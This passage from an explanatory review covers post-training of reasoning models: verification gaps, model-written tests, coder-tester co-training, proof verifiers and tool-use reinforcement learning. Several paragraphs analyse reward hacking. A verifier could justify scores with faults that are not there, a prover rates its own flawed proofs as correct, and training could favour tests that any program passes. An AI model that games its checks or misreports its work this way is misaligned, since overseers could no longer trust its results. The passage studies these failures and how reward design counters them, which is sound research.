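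The token budget that developers set in training also affects whether extra thinking helps later. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning under one fixed token budget makes a model more accurate within that budget but less able to benefit from a larger one. Adding "Wait" made such a model use more tokens but did not restore the benefit.

Training on varied budgets seems to have the opposite effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with an effort setting and a penalty for length. Reinforcement learning widened the range of settings over which more computation improved the model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. At an effort value of 512, the model solved 35% of tasks in one attempt when training was 79% complete, and 41% at the end. This suggests that post-training can teach a model to use a larger budget, which improves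 its results at high effort even if its low-effort score stays the same.

### A search that can last for days

Some current systems search for far longer than any AIME attempt lasts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) is a test built from questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked its 68 conjectures from 652 that were still open in August 2026. To pass, an AI system has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

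Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The attempt includes both the model's reasoning and the code it runs. In the first evaluation, which covered five AI systems, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17. No model that Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of those solutions.

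Two problems out of 68 is a low score on a very hard test, but it may understate what the models can find. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that a model has to write each new proof in Lean as well as discover it. No mathematician had published either result, so the model can't have copied them from its training text.

Post-training probably contributed to these successes, since a model has to stay on one problem through many failed approaches. But pretraining supplied much of the mathematics, Lean caught the errors, and the harness and the $300 budget made a long search possible. Isolating post-training's share would require running Astra's base model on the same problems with the same harness and budget, and no such run is public.

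## How models learn to test their own work

A search helps only if the model can distinguish good results from bad ones. A program is harder to judge than a Countdown answer because it can run without errors and still give a wrong answer on an input its author never tried. Post-training can teach a model to look for such faults, but it can also teach the model to write checks that find few of them.

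### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand means trying one prime after another, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. Computational complexity theory studies this kind of asymmetry, and *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) suggests it as a possible reason why language models often judge answers better than they produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes a similar difference in people between recalling something and recognising it.

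A model that can check its answers can make several attempts and choose among them. If the check is perfect, a model that makes up to k attempts ends with a right answer as often as its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. Researchers call the advantage over a single attempt the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as positive when the answer a verifier picks from several is right more often than a single answer from the model.

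*Mind the Gap* (2024) found no such gap in small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B with nearly every method of checking, even though these models answered a fair number of questions correctly. With some methods, the relative size of the gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining, so part of the ability to check probably comes from pretraining too. The gap also depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* cites one evaluation that found no gap on a set of factual questions, and another that documents cases where models produce answers better than they check them.

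### What an imperfect check is worth

A check can fail in two ways. A false alarm rejects a right answer, and a miss accepts a wrong one. Suppose a model is right in 20% of its attempts and keeps trying until the check accepts one. With f as the false-alarm rate and m as the miss rate,

share of accepted answers that are right = 0.2(1 − f) / (0.2(1 − f) + 0.8m)

| False alarms | Misses | Average number of attempts | Accepted answers that are right |
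|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5 | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.8 | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.6 | 56% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.7 | 31% |

If the check never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some right ones only makes the model take longer. When the check does accept a wrong answer, the model stops and never corrects the mistake. A check that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones still raises the model's accuracy from 20% to 69%, but further attempts can't raise it any higher.

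Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that a weak model cannot match a sufficiently strong one by resampling against imperfect tests. For example, suppose a test passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 5% of the time can reach 34% accuracy by resampling until an answer passes, but a model that is right 40% of the time does better with a single unchecked attempt. When wrong answers were penalized, they found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

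The miss rate also depends on which model made the mistake. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass a fixed set of checks more often. A test suite that was good enough before training may therefore be too weak for the trained model.

### Slow programs that check fast ones

OpenAI described an early example of self-testing in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). When a solution to a contest problem was hard to verify, the company's o3 model often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. Such a program is too slow for the contest's time limits, but it is easy to get right. The model ran both programs on small inputs and compared their outputs.

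In the example OpenAI published, the test generates random strings of up to four letters, each an "a" or a "b". The slow program lists every possible answer for each string, and the test checks that the fast program returns the correct first, middle and last entries. If a bug in the fast program produces a wrong answer, an exhaustive search is unlikely to produce the same one. But the comparison won't reveal that the fast program is too slow on large inputs, or that both programs are based on the same misreading of the problem.

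OpenAI's earlier o1-ioi system relied on a testing procedure that people designed. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it generated 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, ran them on inputs the model had written, grouped the programs whose outputs agreed and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions allowed per problem, while 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. On the same problems and under the same limit, o3 later scored about 396, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. OpenAI used a simpler selection method for o3, generating 1,024 solutions per problem and submitting the 50 that had used the most computation.

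OpenAI says that o3's self-checks emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing them. It doesn't report the share of attempts in which o3 checked its work this way, or o3's score when it didn't. Since o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 183-point difference in their scores came from self-testing.

### Rewarding work that passes hidden tests

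Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, give a more detailed account. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that Moonshot AI had already trained for programming. They call it the base model, but it had been through post-training, so their experiment measures what further post-training adds.

The model was trained by reinforcement learning alone on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these, it had to change an existing code repository. In the other 700, it had to produce something in a command-line environment, such as a working configuration or a file. The model saw a detailed specification but never the tests for the requested behaviour. Training made about one pass through the tasks, with eight attempts at each, or roughly 13,800 attempts. It adjusted only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

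The reward for a repository task is the share of requested checks that the finished work passes, but it drops to zero if any test of existing behaviour now fails. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns 0. The command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward is only the share of checks passed.

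Partial credit lets the model learn from tasks it never finishes, because an attempt that passes nine checks scores higher than one that passes six. Under a pass/fail reward, both would count as failures and the model would learn nothing from them. An attempt scores zero if it causes a regression, meaning it breaks something that used to work, so the model can't gain credit for a new feature while breaking an old one.

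Training with this reward can make good testing more common, even though the reward doesn't score testing directly, because attempts in which the model finds its own mistakes score higher on average. Rechecking becomes more common in mathematical reasoning in the same way.

Mehta and colleagues then compared the two versions of the model on six outside benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro consists of problems in existing repositories, while DeepSWE tasks involve building larger new features. The three versions of Terminal-Bench contain command-line tasks. In SWE-Marathon, the model has to build complete systems, with up to ten hours for each.

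| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
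| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores rose, but the intervals for three of the gains include zero. The large gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving five tasks instead of one. Pooling the results gives stronger evidence. The average gain is 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. The pooled results include Terminal-Bench 4 but not Terminal-Bench 3, because one is a revision of the other.

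Each score after training comes from a single run of the benchmark. The gain on DeepSWE could be larger than the table shows, because the table uses the public baseline, which was higher than the researchers' own. On Terminal-Bench 3, the researchers left out eight of the trained model's runs because the harness failed. Counting those runs as failures would lower the model's score to 10.8%.

### The mistakes the trained model stopped making

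When the untrained model failed, it usually came close to succeeding. In its 83 failed DeepSWE runs, the median run passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the runs broke nothing that had worked before. To find out what training had changed, Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after, and they describe four kinds of mistake.

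In some attempts, the untrained model failed to meet a requirement as written. One specification listed 20 requirements for a web feature, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The model wrote both functions but put them outside the object, and it failed 16 of 137 tests, all for that reason. The trained model put them in the object and passed all 137.

Narrow testing was another problem. A programming-language task required default parameter values to work in both anonymous functions, such as func(a = 1), and named ones, such as func f(a = 1). Both models tested often, but the untrained model supported only the anonymous form and wrote its tests to fit that code, so none of them used the named form. The trained model started with the named example in the specification and then tried several other variants.

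The untrained model also caused regressions. In one task, it had to stop a website's layout from shifting while keeping the visible elements. It did this partly by deleting two components, and in its final review it judged the deletion harmless. Before editing anything, the trained model noted what had to stay.

The last kind of mistake was checking the work against a false assumption. The untrained model treated a two-dimensional physics problem with no reference answer as effectively one-dimensional. It built a one-dimensional solver and tested it on data generated from the same assumption, so the test was bound to pass. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and ran its solver on that input. This exposed an instability, which it fixed before submitting.

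In another case, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files in a standard format, with no reference tool available. It first wrote a compressor, compressed some data and confirmed that its decompressor recovered the original. This check is useful but weaker than the physics test, because the model could make the same mistake about the format in both programs and the decompressor would still recover the original data.

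The trained model did this extra checking without working longer. Its median DeepSWE attempt took 98 steps, down from 150.

These cases are less representative than the scores. The researchers concentrated on tasks that the untrained model had failed and the trained model had solved, so the trained model was bound to look better. They don't report how often each mistake occurred across all attempts, or how often the trained model still made it. They also didn't train a model without partial credit or without the penalty for regressions, so their explanation of which part of the reward taught which habit is plausible but untested. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result, too, because the experiment advertises the sort of data it sells.

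### Does writing more tests help?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on one simple explanation of such gains, that better models write more tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, they analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in Python projects. The standard prompt advised testing edge cases but left the rest to the model.

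Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most problems of the six models, 74.4%, and created new test files in 83.6% of its attempts. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% but created them in only 2.4% of its attempts, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created them in 97.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of testing. To address this, Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts.

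| Model | Change to the prompt | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test file | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test file | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved problems is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the new instruction on most tasks. It solved 27 problems it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved before. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer problems, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

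The study shows that a strong model can fix most of these problems without creating test files, and that asking for them may increase costs with little benefit. It does not show that models can do without checking, because it counts only new Python files whose names mark them as tests. This count misses short checks typed into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests, and GPT-5.2 may have done plenty of both. Telling models not to write test files could also do real harm, since the confidence intervals for the two models given that instruction include losses of up to about 6 percentage points.

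Models used many of their test files to inspect how code behaved. In files from the five models that wrote enough to analyse, print statements outnumbered assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions on problems it solved. Printing a value can help a model work out what unfamiliar code does, but the model still has to detect when the value is wrong.

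The kind of task may also explain why tests mattered so little here. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports a typical change of 14 lines in SWE-bench Verified and 701 in DeepSWE. A short fix in a project with its own test suite leaves less for a new test to catch than a large feature with 20 requirements. The Surge cases, where both models tested often, also suggest that the choice of tests matters more than their number.

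### How a test comes to confirm a mistake

Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders over £100, but a model writing the shop's program misreads this as £100 or more. The model then writes a test that repeats the mistake, expecting a discount on an order of exactly £100. The program passes, and the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compares this to common-mode failure in engineering, in which a single cause makes two components fail together.

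Models write worse tests when they have seen the faulty program. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for three sets of programming tasks and kept programs whose faults were fairly hard to detect. Tests written after the faulty code found 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code found 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not seem to help. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

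When models write their own tests, the expected outputs seem to be a bigger weakness than the choice of inputs. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its own programs passed up to 40% more often than on the real tests. When the model generated random inputs and the outputs came from correct solutions, its programs passed at most 5% more often. Even the tests with model-written outputs caught some errors.

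It is less clear that models are worse at catching their own mistakes than those of other models. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) had several families of models write tests for their own and one another's code repairs. On average, tests accepted 16.1% of wrong repairs when the same model wrote both the test and the repair, and 18.7% when different models did. This suggests that the test writer's skill matters more than its independence. But when Qwen3-8B, a small model, misread a task, its own tests accepted 13.2% of its wrong repairs, compared with 2.6% for tests from a separate writer.

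Reinforcement learning can make useless tests more common. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, so a useless test becomes more likely if it comes with a correct program. If a model already solves 80% of the tasks in its training data, most of its useless tests will appear in successful attempts. Good tests still gain an advantage by helping the model solve some of the remaining 20%, but the difference may be small, and a penalty for length would favour useless tests because they are shorter. If the model's own tests also decided its reward, the easiest way to raise the reward would be to write tests that any program passes.

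Cuadron and Gupta found that ten current coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, check their own work poorly. Their benchmark gives an agent 20 requests in a row on the same repository, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of an undetected mistake. When five models judged whether finished programs were correct, they were right 53% of the time. A check that accurate on both correct and incorrect programs would raise the 20% accuracy in the earlier calculation to only 22%.

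### Training the coder and the tester together

Developers can reward tests directly if rewarding correct programs does not reliably produce good ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called CURE. For each problem, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and the trainer runs every program on every test. A small set of trusted tests supplied with the problem determines which programs count as correct.

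A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a reward equal to the number of wrong programs it rejects, so a test that accepts everything earns nothing. A test that rejects even one correct program gets a penalty equal to the number of wrong programs it accepts.

The reward comes from an analysis of when imperfect tests can pick out the better of two programs. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. More tests then make the choice more reliable only if this quantity is positive:

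μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

Here p is the share of tests that are correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes an incorrect one. If only 40% of tests are correct, a is 40% and b is 10%, then μ is 0.24 − 0.06, or 0.18. With enough tests, the correct program will pass more of them than the wrong one, even though most of the tests are wrong. This works because the mistakes in incorrect tests usually don't match those in the wrong program. When they do match, b might rise to 50%. Then μ is −0.06, and adding tests makes the model more likely to choose the wrong program.

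After training on 4,500 problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved much more as a tester than as a programmer. On a sample of problems from the contest site CodeForces, the share of its tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3%, while its single-attempt accuracy rose from 7.3% to 12.1%. When it wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose among them, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 25.9%. A smaller model that already reasoned at length gained less on the same measure, from 38.5% to 40.2%.

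Two comparisons help explain the result. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only to write programs, its tests did not become more accurate. When they rewarded a test whenever all the correct programs passed it, the tests became too permissive, and wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. CURE needs no reference programs, but it does need trusted tests during training, which keep the model from being rewarded for its own misunderstandings.

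In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a verifier to search for inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. The team first used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate only successful attempts, and then reinforcement learning. Using these inputs to choose among candidates improved accuracy by up to 10 to 15 points over other methods that run the programs.

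### Checking a proof without a test suite

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language can't be checked by running tests, and a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, called the verifier, to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier had to list any faults in a proof and predict its score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

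A verifier could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score and justifying it with faults that weren't there. The researchers therefore added a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier's rating of the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

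The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues then made honest assessment part of its reward, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof and 0.24 on the assessment. The table shows the reward in several cases, assuming the meta-verifier finds no fault with the assessment's reasoning.

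| Actual score of the proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a fault always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and repairing it earns more still. The trained model could also use its assessments to choose among proofs. On 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated highest out of 32 scored well above its average proof. But the DeepSeek verifier assigned those scores, so they are not independent evidence.

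Human experts graded the competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early only if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. The study includes no version trained without the reward for honest assessment, so we can't tell how much that reward contributed and how much came from the search.

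Requiring all 64 analyses to accept a proof is a sensible way to avoid missing flaws. If each analysis has a 10% chance of spotting a subtle flaw, independently of the others, a majority vote will almost certainly accept the proof, but all 64 will overlook the flaw only about once in 850 times. The requirement also rejects more sound proofs. If each analysis wrongly faults a sound proof 1% of the time, the proof has only a 53% chance of passing. And since one model writes both the proofs and the analyses, their errors may not be independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that when judges tend to miss the same errors, adding more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

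## Learning to use tools

A model that grades its own proof can miss an error for the same reason it made it. A tool gives the model information from outside itself. A Python interpreter returns the result of running a program, and a search engine returns text the model may never have memorised. But the model still has to decide when to call a tool and what to do with the result, and it can learn both in post-training.

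### One attempt, call by call

Suppose the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 200,000. With a Python interpreter, an attempt goes like this:

1. The prompt explains that the model can run Python and how to mark its code.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a short program, then the marker that ends the code.
3. The harness detects the marker, pauses the model and sends the program to a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little harm.
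4. The harness inserts the program's output, or its error message, into the context after the code.
5. The model continues from there, either with another program or with its answer.

The model only writes text, and the harness does everything else. In *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), the harness passes on only the last line of an error message and normally allows one call per attempt. After that, it ignores further requests and the model has to finish in text. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a search engine instead of an interpreter. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

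### Leaving the tool's output out of the update

A finished attempt contains text written by the model and text returned by its tools. GRPO raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so without a correction it would also train the model to produce the Wikipedia passages its searches return. If the model writes 300 tokens and its searches return 1,500, five sixths of the tokens in the update would come from the search engine. After a failed attempt, the update would make the retrieved passages less likely, including accurate ones.

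Trainers therefore mask the tool's output, so that only tokens the model wrote contribute to the update. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model both ways. Its average score on seven question-answering tests was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it.

The model can still read the masked text, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that text, so training reinforces good use of the results. *R-Search* (2025) also has the model write out the evidence it finds in the retrieved documents. The training update includes that passage because the model wrote it.

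### How a reward for the answer teaches when to call

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a long calculation. It uses the interpreter in four of them and gets three right. In the other four it calculates in text and gets one right. Half the attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the attempts that used the interpreter and −2 for the others, so training makes the model more likely to use the interpreter on problems like this one.

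On an easier problem, three of the four attempts with the tool might succeed, and three of the four without it. The advantages then add up to zero in both sets, so training pushes the model neither towards the tool nor away from it. Because the model's choice can depend on the problem, it can learn to call the interpreter for one kind of problem and not for another, even though the reward depends only on the answer. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, with a reward only for correct answers.

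This works only if some attempts already include a call, so developers often begin with SFT on examples of tool use from another model. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a weakness of SFT, which is that the model learns from situations that another model's actions led to, while its own mistakes may lead to different ones. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) adds that models trained this way often fail to adapt their tool use to the difficulty of the task.

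Training can also reward the tool calls themselves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that gives credit for the right tool name, parameter names and parameter values. But when Li and colleagues penalized code that failed to run, they found no improvement, perhaps because the penalty encouraged overly simple programs.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tried a reward bonus for calling the interpreter early, and training became unstable. When every attempt in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so GRPO gives about half of them a negative advantage just because their calls came later than average.

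### Separating the tool from the training

When a model scores higher after training with a tool, the gain may come from the tool, the training or the combination. Telling these apart requires scoring both the starting model and the trained model, each with and without the tool. In these studies, the starting model has often already learned to follow instructions, so it is often not a base model.

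In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report scores with and without a search tool, both before and after training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with the tool. Their test included 100 "bridge" questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model has to find the director before it can search for the nationality. On these, with one attempt per question, search raised the starting model's score from 1.1% to 36.3%. The trained model scored 1.7% without search and 33.5% with it, so nearly all of the gain came from the tool.

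With 64 attempts, the starting model solved 3 questions without search and 77 with it, while the trained model solved 9 without search and 81 with it. The trained model's four-question lead with search could be due to chance. The scores without search may also understate what the models know. On questions that compare two things, the starting model scored only 1.5% without search, although many of these questions have two possible answers. It probably often failed to answer in the required form.

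### Three experiments from 2025

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to use a Python interpreter. They took written solutions to mathematics problems, replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and fine-tuned the model on the results. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 40.9% after fine-tuning and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. It had the interpreter both times, so the 26-point gain came from training. Reinforcement learning also cut the average response from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, as code replaced long calculations.

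In ToRL, Li and colleagues skipped SFT and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model directly. The model reached 43.3% on the same exam, with one attempt at each problem. This was about 14 points, or roughly four of the 30 problems, above a version trained without a tool. The paper also reports an average of 62.1% over five tests, but the five scores in its table average 56.1%.

Search-R1's best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven tests, compared with 30.4% for the strongest untrained baseline, which retrieved passages once and then answered. The table uses the Search-R1 version that started from an instruction-following model, because the untrained baselines did too. It also includes an experiment from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) on BeyondAIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

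| Study | Starting model, no tool | Starting model, tool | Trained, no tool | Trained, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, bridge questions | 1.1% | 36.3% | 1.7% | 33.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, seven tests | 18.1% | 20.6–30.4% | 27.1% | 38.5% |
| Feng and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | not reported | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| Cheng and colleagues, BeyondAIME, SFT only | 54.3% | 50.3% | 34.1% | 53.5% |

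Jin, Feng and their colleagues got the third score by training a separate model without the tool. Zhai, Cheng and their colleagues took the tool away from a model trained to use it, which is a harsher test.

The Search-R1 row suggests that training taught the model to search well, though the result depends on the untrained baseline. Search-R1 gained 20.4 points, while training alone adds 9.0. The closer baseline is an untrained model that, like Search-R1's, chooses its own searches as it reasons. That model gains only 2.5 points from the tool, so nearly 9 of the 20.4 points appear only when the tool and training are combined. If the starting model is instead given passages retrieved once, it gains 12.3 points. Adding the 9.0 from training gives 21.3, close to Search-R1's gain, so this baseline shows no extra benefit from combining the two.

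### A 2026 recipe

Cheng and colleagues began with Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, and found that access to an interpreter made them worse. On BeyondAIME, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, and the 30-billion-parameter model's from 66.0% to 58.0%. The smaller model averaged only 0.07 interpreter calls per attempt and the larger one almost none, so something in the tool-use prompt evidently disrupted their reasoning.

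Even when a model did call a tool, it could do so too late. In one counting problem, the larger model worked in text until it reached 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be a count. It then wrote a program that contained the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, which the model gave as its answer. After training, the model ran code at each stage of the same method and got the right answer, 88.

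Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on solutions from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes short programs and reuses their variables in later calls. They chose problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved much more often with the tool than without it. In an experiment with the smaller model, training on these problems led to 75.0% accuracy on HMMT25, another mathematics competition, compared with 69.6% for randomly chosen problems.

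Reinforcement learning followed, on very hard problems and with no reward for calling the tool. Its stability depended on when SFT stopped. After one pass of SFT through the examples, the larger model called the tool often but to little effect, and reinforcement learning later collapsed. It also collapsed when SFT ran for 16 passes, by which point the model had begun to copy the teacher's quirks. Reinforcement learning remained stable when it started from the model after eight passes.

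The finished models scored 96.7% and 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 49.3% for ReTool's Qwen2.5 model. The Qwen3 models were much stronger to begin with, so the training recipe can't explain the whole difference. Scores this high also make it hard to compare methods on this exam.

### What text can't reach within a token limit

Lin and Xu argue that an interpreter makes a model reliable and also lets it find solutions that it can't find using text alone. Their first proof uses a problem whose answer includes the output of a random function. A model with the tool can look up the output, while a model without it has to guess. If the output is 20 bits long, about one guess in a million is right. The proof is sound, but it only shows that a tool can supply information the model lacks.

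Their second argument is that a program can stay short as the problem grows. A program that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens whether N is a hundred or ten million. In text, the model has to write out each check, so a large enough N will exceed any token limit that the program fits within.

One of Lin and Xu's examples is a competition problem about a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon when a and b differ. The model turned the geometry into an equation, then wrote a 27-line program that tested all 10,000 pairs and printed 940. At 50 tokens per pair, the same search in text would take 500,000 tokens. Their limit was 16,384 tokens, enough for about 330 pairs.

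That comparison assumes the text solution has to follow the same method, but here a shorter one exists. A side as long as the radius spans a sixth of the circle. If a is tiny, the n sides of length b span about n/6 of the circle, and if b is tiny, the m sides of length a span about m/6. When one of m and n is above 6 and the other is below it, the total passes through exactly one full circle as the lengths change, and at that point the polygon fits. A little more work rules out all other pairs, which leaves 2 × 5 × 94 = 940. The problem can therefore be solved in a few lines of text, though the interpreter was still useful because it let the model succeed without finding the shortcut.

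The argument also assumes that the model can write the right program and that the result fits in the context. Lin and Xu count tokens but not running time, so a program could count as efficient even if it would run for a thousand years. They also choose the problem size after fixing the token limit, so the proof doesn't show whether any particular exam problem needs a tool. Having a tool doesn't limit what a model could write, because the model can decline to use it. Lin and Xu conclude that the model loses nothing, but the Qwen3 models lost accuracy when they had a tool they hardly used.

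Lin and Xu's experiment supports the practical claim less clearly than they suggest. Given 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems, a Qwen3-8B model trained with an interpreter solved 82.0%, while the original model, using only text, solved 68.4%. The trained model also led by about 9 points on the problems least suited to programming. But these results don't separate the effect of training from that of the tool, because they don't include the original model with an interpreter or the trained model without one.

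### Choosing among many tools

Office work can involve dozens of tools, and the model has to find the right ones. To test whether training helps with this, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 tasks involving calendars, email, customer records and similar systems. They work at Scale, a company that sells training data.

Each task came with a rubric, a list of specific things a good attempt should do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each item as pass or fail, and the reward was the share of essential items passed. An attempt that passed three of five essential items earned 0.6, so unfinished attempts still gave GRPO a training signal, as they did with Mehta and colleagues' partial credit.

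The team tested the model on MCP Atlas, a benchmark named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

| Measure on MCP Atlas | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage of rubric items | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Pass rate at the 0.50 threshold | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Pass rate at the 0.75 threshold | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The pass rates doubled while coverage rose by only 7 points. This can happen because a small improvement can be enough to move a task past the pass threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, completing three items out of five instead of two turns a failure into a pass. Dumitru and colleagues report that the trained model made fewer failed calls, chose more suitable tools and usually declared the task finished. The untrained model often continued until it reached the step limit.

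Both scores are from a model with tools, so the gain comes from training rather than from access to tools. But Scale built both the training data and the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with a style of task and rubric that other tests don't share.

A sample attempt published with the results shows how such tasks go wrong. Asked about support tickets and customer feedback, the model picked the wrong ticket, then looked up its first commenter and that person's last login. It searched for the feedback data in a finance tool, matched a name to an unrelated share listing and requested its price history twice. Its final answer wrongly reported a 100% fall in billing tickets.

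### Needless calls and missing tools

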